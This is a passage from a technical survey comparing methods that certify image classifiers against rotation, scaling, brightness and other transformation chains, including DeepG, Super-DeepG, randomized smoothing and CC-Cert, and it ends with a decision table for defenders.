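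In one example, a pixel of a rotated digit has values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best line below these five values is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. The search finds a violation of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so lowering the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ gives a lower bound that holds for every angle from 0 to 45 degrees.

A second program then propagates the bounds through the network layer by layer and checks that the correct label's score stays above all the others. If the check succeeds for every piece, the network gives the correct label over the whole range. The deployed system classifies each picture once, without adding noise or taking a vote.

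On CIFAR-10, Balunović and colleagues tested a chain of scaling by up to 1%, rotation by up to 1 degree, contrast changes of up to 1% and brightness changes of up to 0.001. DeepG certified 54.4% of the images that the network labeled correctly, or 43 of 100 test images. An earlier method, which encloses each pixel in a fixed interval, certified none. These ranges are very narrow, with the largest brightness change being about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

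### Why the enclosure becomes loose or slow

The enclosure also contains images that no transformation produces, because each pixel can lie anywhere between its two lines, independently of its neighbors. The verifier has to prove the label for these images too. Splitting the parameter ranges into smaller pieces brings the lines closer together, but ten pieces per parameter means 10,000 pieces for a chain with four parameters.

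The network's layers add their own slack, which can matter even when the enclosure is exact. Without clipping, a contrast and brightness change gives a pixel the value (1 + c)x + b. This is linear in c and b, so both of DeepG's linear bounds can match it exactly. Yet when Li and colleagues ran DeepG on CIFAR-10 for changes of ±40% in both contrast and brightness, it certified 0.0% of the images, compared with 82.4% for their own method. *GSmooth* lists the same 0.0% without identifying who ran the test, so it may not be a second confirmation. It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from slack, since an unsmoothed network may actually change its label somewhere in such a wide range.

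Large networks take a long time to verify. For rotations of up to 2 degrees on CIFAR-10, Balunović and colleagues needed an average of 25 seconds to enclose the images. The verifier then took 528 seconds per image for a residual network with 312,000 neurons and 1,652 seconds for one with 558,000. It certified 82.2% of the images that the larger network labeled correctly, but that network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 40.2%, because training it to make proofs easier reduced its accuracy.

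### Provable training and faster verifiers

How a network is trained can matter as much as how tight the bounds are. For shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction on MNIST, DeepG certified 12.0% of correctly labeled images for a network with ordinary training, and 77.0% for one trained on shifted images and on attacks with small pixel changes.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) made verification part of training. Its verifier, FGV, goes back to a fixed interval for each pixel, which is looser than DeepG's linear bounds but much faster to compute. The interpolation weights depend only on the transformation and the image size, so a graphics processor can calculate them once and reuse them for a whole batch.

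At each training step, they draw random parameters θ and place a small interval around them. The network then minimizes

κ ℓ(f(φ(x, θ)), y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(f̂, y),

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, y the correct label and κ a weight. The list f̂ contains the worst scores that the interval allows: the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest for every other label. Over many steps, these small intervals cover the whole range.

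For a chain of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness changes on MNIST, the new method raised certified accuracy from DeepG's 34.0% to 92.6% and cut the time per image from 155 seconds to about 0.005. On the CIFAR-10 chain described above, it certified 49% of DeepG's 100 test images and 42.3% of the full test set of 10,000, and cut the time per image from 163 seconds to 2.7. The ranges of the changes stayed the same, however. Smoothing certified 70.2% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees with brightness changes of up to 10%, which is ten times the angle and a hundred times the brightness change in the CIFAR-10 chain.

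For rotation alone, the two approaches are much closer. Yang, Laurel and colleagues certified 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 70.6% for smoothing. They also certified a network that predicts a steering angle, a task where a majority vote over labels doesn't directly apply. For camera rotations of up to 2 degrees, their training reduced the average worst-case error from a useless 97.6 degrees to 8.1 degrees.

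*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, the newest of these verifiers, developed with aircraft runway detection in mind. It keeps DeepG's linear bounds but replaces both slow steps in their calculation. The best line below a set of sampled values must touch at least one of them, since otherwise it could be raised. Super-DeepG therefore finds the best allowed slope through each sampled point and keeps the best of the resulting lines. To correct for violations between samples, it divides the range into many equal parts and checks them all at once, instead of repeatedly refining the worst part. A graphics processor can do both steps for all pixels in parallel.

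For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG and DeepG each certified 65% of 100 images, but Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds per image instead of 2,390. The largest speedup, on MNIST, was 526-fold. In these comparisons, Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor and DeepG on an older central processor. Yang, Laurel and colleagues had measured DeepG at 78 seconds per image for the same range of CIFAR-10 rotations, also with 65% certified. Compared with that time, Super-DeepG would be about ten times faster if the settings matched.

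The larger practical gain is for networks that the defender can't retrain. On the CIFAR-10 network behind the 65% result, which had no interval-based training, FGV never got above 23%. On Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels), Super-DeepG certified 18% of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees. That network had no geometric training and labeled 59% of the unaltered images correctly.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues report no results for chains or for photometric changes, but they note that compositions fit the same mathematics. Longer chains would reduce the speed advantage because the correction step divides every parameter's range. With 250 divisions per parameter, a chain of four would require checking 3.9 billion cells for each pixel in each piece.

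They reject smoothing for safety-critical use because its guarantee is not deterministic. But the defender chooses the error level, and lowering it reduces the certifiable length only slightly. When all 100,000 copies receive the same label, lowering the error level from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable length from 3.81 to 3.64. Having to classify many copies of every incoming picture may be a stronger reason to avoid smoothing in an aircraft.

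### When chance sets the parameters

Some changes, such as the tilt of a loose camera mount, are random rather than chosen by an attacker. For these, *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability that an ordinary network changes its label when the parameters of the change come from a stated distribution. It treats the network as a black box and works for any chain of changes that the defender can simulate, including one that interpolates twice.

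Let Z be the largest change in any label's probability when the picture is transformed, and let d be half the gap between the top two probabilities on the original picture. If Z is less than d, the top label stays on top. The Chernoff–Cramér bound limits how often Z can reach d:

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td) for every t > 0.

The bound holds because e^(tZ) is never negative and is at least e^(td) whenever Z reaches d. Suppose the top two probabilities are 90% and 10%, so d is 0.4. If Z is 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and 0.3 in the rest, the bound is 1.6% at t = 20 and 0.07% at t = 50.

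The average of e^(tZ) has to be estimated from samples. Pautov and colleagues transform each picture 200 times at random, take the smallest bound over 500 values of t, and repeat this 30 times. They keep the largest of the 30 bounds and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin. Their theorem shows that the result has a negligible chance of being too low, but only if the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about the same as its mean.

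Rare failures break this assumption. If the label changes in one case in 10,000, the standard deviation at large t can approach 100 times the mean, and the theorem then allows an error probability of more than 99%. A set of 6,000 samples would contain no such failure 55% of the time. When no sample reaches d, raising t can push the estimated bound toward zero, which is how the method arrives at failure probabilities below one in ten billion. The theorem also assumes t is fixed in advance, while the algorithm chooses it after seeing the samples. A Clopper–Pearson bound needs no assumption about Z, and 6,000 samples without a failure give an upper bound of 0.12% on the failure probability, at an error level of 0.001.

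The results on chains are another reason for caution. For rotations of up to 10 degrees with brightness changes of up to 40% on CIFAR-10, a network trained on transformed images had a failure bound below one in 10,000 on 27.6% of images. In a grid test, it classified 30.4% of images correctly at every setting, so the figures are consistent. For scaling with brightness, however, an ordinary network had 10.4% of its images certified at one in ten billion, but only 10.2% were classified correctly at every grid setting. If both figures come from the same 500 images, at least one certified image failed at a setting on a coarse grid. A failure found on such a grid very probably fills at least a ten-billionth of the range.

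Even a correct bound for random changes doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the change. Suppose rotations range over ±10 degrees and brightness changes over ±40%, and the classifier fails in a region 0.2 degrees wide and 0.8 percentage points of brightness high. A uniformly random change would land there about once in 10,000 tries, but an attacker who finds the region can use it every time. Pautov and colleagues state that they do not analyze the worst case.

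The bound also depends on the assumed distribution. If some settings are up to 50 times as common in practice as the defender assumed, a failure probability of 0.01% can become 0.5%.

The distributional guarantee of Fischer and colleagues is also probabilistic, but it treats the picture as random and lets the attacker choose the angle. Their method uses sample pictures to estimate a limit on interpolation error that holds with high probability for new pictures from the same source, then smooths with enough pixel noise to absorb an error of that size. This avoids calculating a separate error limit for every picture, but it gives no guarantee for any particular picture. An attacker who can also choose the picture could look for one with an unusually large interpolation error.

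### Smoothing for other chains

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) smooths over image deformations. One version uses six numbers to describe an affine map, which can combine rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. Adding another affine change therefore adds no parameters, whereas a grid grows with each added change. *DeformRS* does not cover photometric changes.

The parameters of affine maps, like those of scaling with a shift, don't add when one map is applied after another. The Gaussian rule is exact if the software adds the noise to the attacker's six parameters and then interpolates once. A system that receives an already transformed picture can't do this, so its certificate would have to account for how the maps combine and for the second interpolation.

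Another version of *DeformRS* gives every pixel its own displacement, which includes all geometric chains as special cases. It reaches a certified accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10 for displacements with an L2 norm of 2 pixels. But shifting a whole CIFAR-10 image by 2 pixels moves 1,024 pixels and has a norm of 64, so the certificate only covers deformations too small to see.

The surrogate network in *GSmooth*, which imitates transformations without a usable formula, has the form H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)): one part encodes the parameters, another encodes the picture, and a third turns the sum into the transformed picture. The defender adds noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the parameters and noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the internal sum. The certified radius is

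R = [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)] / (2M), where M is the largest value of √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²) over the allowed range.

D measures how far the transformation is from being additive inside the surrogate. If D is zero, the formula reduces to the Gaussian rule. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64 for D = 0, 0.57 for D = 0.1 and 0.13 for D = 1.

The surrogate could in principle imitate a whole chain that is not resolvable, such as brightness followed by gamma. The only chain with a reported result is contrast with brightness, where the surrogate certifies 82.5% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as TSS. It does worse than TSS on rotation (65.6% against 70.6%) and scaling (54.3% against 58.8%), but it certifies 44.6% for zoom blur and 45.3% for pixelation, for which TSS has no certificate.

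Two of its assumptions are hard to check. The first is that M is the maximum over the whole range. If the search misses the peak, the radius will be too large. The second is that the surrogate's error is at most ε. Allowing for this error reduces the radius to R(1 − Aε), where A depends on the surrogate's derivatives. Testing a few transformations can only give an estimate of ε.

### Changes described in words

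Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify robustness to changes such as a different shape, style or background. They use CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in the same space and picks the label whose text vector is closest to the image's. Two texts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. Rotating the part of the image's vector that lies in this plane gives a path toward the second description.

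Along the path, the score difference between any two labels has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C. Solving for its zeros gives the exact points where the label can change, without sampling. In one example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path toward "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

The proof covers vectors on this path, but applying it to real pictures requires assuming that their vectors follow the path. The certificate can allow for a stated distance between the path and the real vectors, but Yang, Montague and colleagues don't measure that distance and leave the user to specify it. The path also doesn't give a range of angles or brightness levels, so the method can't replace a certificate for a chain of geometric and photometric changes. It is more useful for finding descriptions that a model is likely to confuse.

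### A decision rule

| Who sets the parameters | Chain | Network and images | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker | Contrast with brightness, with or without blur and whole-pixel translation; gamma with contrast | Any size | Smoothing with random transformations |
| An attacker | Rotation or scaling, followed by brightness | Any size, if hours of certification are acceptable | Smoothing with grid points |
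| An attacker | Several geometric changes over narrow ranges | Small network, images up to about 64 by 64 pixels | A deterministic verifier |
| An attacker | A change without a usable formula | Small images | A surrogate network, if its error has a reliable limit |
| Chance, with a known distribution | Any chain the defender can simulate | Any size | Random tests with a Clopper–Pearson bound |

The constraints of the deployed system can override the first two rows of the table. If the system has time to classify each picture only once, or if its users accept no sampling error, a deterministic verifier is the only option in the table that works against an attacker. The defender will then probably have to narrow the ranges. A defender who can retrain the network should start with the method of Yang, Laurel and colleagues. One with a fixed network should start with Super-DeepG for a single geometric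 change and DeepG for a chain.

None of these methods gives a practical certificate for wide ranges of combined rotation and scaling on ImageNet-sized images. The defender may be able to remove one of the changes before classification, for example by using a phone's tilt sensor to level the picture. For rotation, the certificate then has to cover only the sensor's error and the effects of the extra interpolation.
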